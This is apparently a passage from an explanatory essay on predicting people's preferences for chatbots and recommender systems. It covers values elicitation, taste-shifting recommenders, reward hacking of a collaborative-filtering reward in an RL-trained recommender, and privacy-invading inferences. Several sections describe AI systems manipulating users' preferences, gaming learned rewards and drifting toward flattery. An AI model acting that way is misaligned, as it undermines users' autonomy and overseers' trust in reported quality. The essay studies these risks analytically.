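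Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who compare chatbot answers for developers usually judge how well each answer follows instructions or meets some other standard, rather than which answer would be best for their own lives. A rating predicted from these comparisons is then a prediction of what Ana would consider a good answer by that standard.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. They suggest, for example, that a good assistant would admit uncertainty about what someone wants, and would help them understand a hard choice without making it for them. Such an assistant would still need to predict each user's preferences, but it would use them as evidence about how to help, not as the goal.

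### Asking people for their values

Researchers can also ask people about their values directly. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a choice because doing so is part of living well for them. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second check reflects a value, because the first just establishes that the meal is possible.

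In their method, a chatbot interviews people about how to respond to a particular message, such as a request for advice about abortion. If someone answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to. It then lists what they paid attention to on a "values card", which makes vague words more precise. Three people who say they value honesty might get different cards. One might be about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, another about noticing how one's words could mislead, and another about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

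Participants then judge which of two values is wiser for a given context. The judgments form a network called the moral graph, which developers could use to train a model. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive messages. They report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and that 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest.

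A values card contains reasons that a star rating leaves out, but it is still one person's report about one situation. A model that uses the card in another situation has to predict how the person would apply it there. Three messages are a tiny share of what people ask chatbots, and Klingefjord and colleagues list the ability to transfer to new situations among their six requirements. So the problem of empty cells remains, though each filled cell may contain more useful information.

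Participants also said they left the interview with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. The chatbot may have helped them discover values they already had, or it may have influenced which values they adopted.

### Systems that change what people want

A recommender can influence people much more than a single interview, because it chooses what they see every day. Suppose Ana would rate news analysis 4 and angry video clips 3. After a month of watching only clips, she would rate clips 5 and analysis 2. A service that always shows her analysis gets 4 points a day. One that always shows her clips gets 3 points a day for 30 days and 5 points a day from then on. The totals are equal after 60 days, and after a year the clips have 1,765 points and the analysis has 1,460.

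Both services could predict every rating correctly. The clips were the worse choice all year if we judge by Ana's original tastes, but better than analysis if we judge by her new ones. We can't tell from her ratings alone which tastes should count.

If the service planned only a month ahead, it would choose analysis, which earns 120 points in that time, compared with 90 for clips. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive to change Ana's tastes in this example. But if she started watching clips for some other reason and her tastes changed, the service would then keep showing her clips even with a short horizon.

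Micah Carroll and colleagues argued in papers from 2022 and 2024 that systems that serve people's current preferences risk manipulating those people. Preventing this requires distinguishing legitimate changes in preferences from illegitimate ones, and the 2024 paper explains why it isn't obvious how to do so. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same difficulty. If interaction helps to form people's preferences, we can't tell whether a system respects their agency or shapes what they want just from the fact that it satisfies the preferences they express.

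Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a system could gain by overriding someone's preferences even when it is almost certain what they are. Suppose that serving Ana's present preferences is worth 10 points. The system could instead make her want something that is very easy to provide. It gives a 1% chance to the possibility that her new wants would count as what she really wants, in which case satisfying them is worth 100 points. Otherwise, the result is worth 9.5 points by her original preferences. The expected value of changing her is

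0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4

which is more than 10. They define overriding as putting a person in a situation where their own behaviour serves their original reward function badly. A developer would need to know that function to apply the definition, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. The definition also has an odd consequence. Because it has no neutral starting point, a system that fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding them too.

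Friends, teachers and books also change what people want, often for the better. If preferences changed only through learning, a system could aim for what people would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. But preferences also change when people drift, decide to live differently, or adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings. In these cases, the later preferences needn't be better informed than the earlier ones.

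Other people's ratings could at least help measure a system's influence. If a service randomly gave some users a version without personalisation, the difference between the two groups' later tastes would show how much personalisation had changed people on average, but not whether the change was good. DeliberationBench used the effects of deliberation as a standard for judging chatbots' influence on political opinions, but there is no obvious equivalent for taste in films or news.

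### Training a model to earn high predicted ratings

Developers can also use predicted ratings as rewards when they train another model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, studied this with a small language model that read a person's history of Amazon products and recommended what they might want next. A separate, fixed collaborative filtering model scored each recommendation for that person, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to earn higher scores.

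Training the language model on the scores made its recommendations less varied, even though the scores depended on the person. Its first recommendations to 15,750 people included 1,317 different beauty products before training and 837 afterwards. When the scoring model ranked the products directly, its first choices included 3,407 different products. The scores therefore contained information about individual tastes that the language model had not learned to use.

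To find out why, the team split each score into two parts:

score = (the item's average score across people) + (how far this person's score is from that average)

The first part is the same for everyone, like a film's offset in the Netflix model, and the second depends on the person. The researchers trained separate models on each part. The table shows how many different products were recommended first, and how often a person's actual next product was among the top ten recommendations.

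| Reward used for training | Beauty: different products | Beauty: next product in top ten | Sports: different products | Sports: next product in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| Item's average only | 32 | 3.2% | 15 | 3.1% |
| Person's difference from the average only | 1,830 | 8.1% | 699 | 4.3% |
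| The same difference, rescaled for each item | 1,915 | 8.2% | 1,652 | 4.6% |

Training on the average alone nearly eliminated personalisation. Li and colleagues conclude that the item's average contributed to the loss of variety under the full score, but they don't estimate how much. The average probably had this effect because recommending items with high averages raises the reward for almost everyone, while using the other part of the score requires learning what suits each person. Training on random rewards hardly changed the number of different products recommended. Making the penalty for drifting from the earlier model ten times as strong did little to prevent the loss of variety.

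Overall accuracy on beauty products hardly fell, which could have hidden the larger drop for people whose next product was only moderately popular. Across the two product categories and two ways of representing products, the model found that product for 9% to 56% fewer of these people after training on the full score.

Subtracting each item's average and rescaling the rest reduced the problem without changing the scoring model, but it also discards some real information. A film's high average can mean that the film is good, and a recommender that ignored the average could recommend a poor film because Ana would dislike it less than other people do. How much of the average to remove depends on whether the aim is to find what is generally good or what suits a particular person.

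The experiments used imperfect scores and records of past purchases, so they don't show how people would have responded to the recommendations. Even if ratings were predicted perfectly, leaving no errors in the scores to exploit, training would still favour anything that earns high ratings, including flattery, which became more common after fine-tuning in PRISM-X.

Using stated values as the target may not avoid this. *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum post by the moral graph's designers, argued that values are closer than preferences to what people really care about, so optimising for them should be less harmful. A commenter replied that training a model hard to produce text people rate highly on those values would still reward it for manipulating the raters, and recommended optimising only mildly and staying close to normal human text.

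This objection applies to using predictions as a training target, and it is weaker when the predictions only help people choose. The Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings to select a few drafts, which participants then judge. Selecting the highest-scoring drafts can still favour drafts with flaws that the predictions miss, but participants have a chance to notice those flaws.

### Inferences about people who never answered

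Predictions can wrong the person they describe even when their use is harmless. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a platform that could infer whether a user has a particular disease. Knowing early might help the user, but privacy is a reason not to make the inference at all.

Collaborative filtering makes this possible even if the user has never mentioned their health. Suppose 2% of people have a disease, and half of them like a certain set of articles, compared with 5% of everybody else. Some people with the disease have disclosed it, so the system can learn this pattern. If Ana likes the articles, the probability that she has the disease is

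(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 17%

Her probability has risen from 2% to 17% because of what other people disclosed. If the inference is right, the platform knows something she chose not to share. It is probably wrong, though, and she might get worrying adverts about a disease she doesn't have. She could avoid this by hiding which articles she likes, but she would have to know that this was revealing. Participants in PRISM-X found it less acceptable for a model to infer their preferences from other information than to ask for them.

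The predictions are also less accurate for some people than for others, and can be worst for people with unusual tastes, as in the joke study. A system may also treat someone as a typical member of their religion or party. Even when its predictions are right, the person may resent that nobody asked them.

But a pooled model's predictions are even worse for unusual people, because it doesn't account for their differences. Suppose a pooled model correctly predicts 80% of typical people's choices and 40% of unusual people's, and a personalised model raises these figures to 90% and 45%. Predictions improve for both groups, but the gap between them grows from 40 to 45 percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about the worst-off group should prefer the personalised model, but may not if equal treatment matters more to them.

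Asking people about every preference isn't a good alternative to predicting them. Constant questions take time, and people may stop reading them, as with cookie banners. Asking can also require people to reveal more than a system would otherwise know. To get equally accurate predictions, someone with unusual tastes has to disclose more than someone with common tastes, who can get good predictions after giving a few ratings.

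This comparison with pooled models addresses the accuracy complaint better than the privacy complaint, since a pooled model doesn't need to infer anything about Ana. Developers could reduce the conflict by asking people before predicting their views on sensitive subjects such as health, and by using the group's average for anyone who declines. They could also let people see and correct what the system has inferred. But Stray and colleagues caution that feeling in control is different from having control. For example, Ana's correction would achieve nothing if the system inferred the same thing again from her other ratings.
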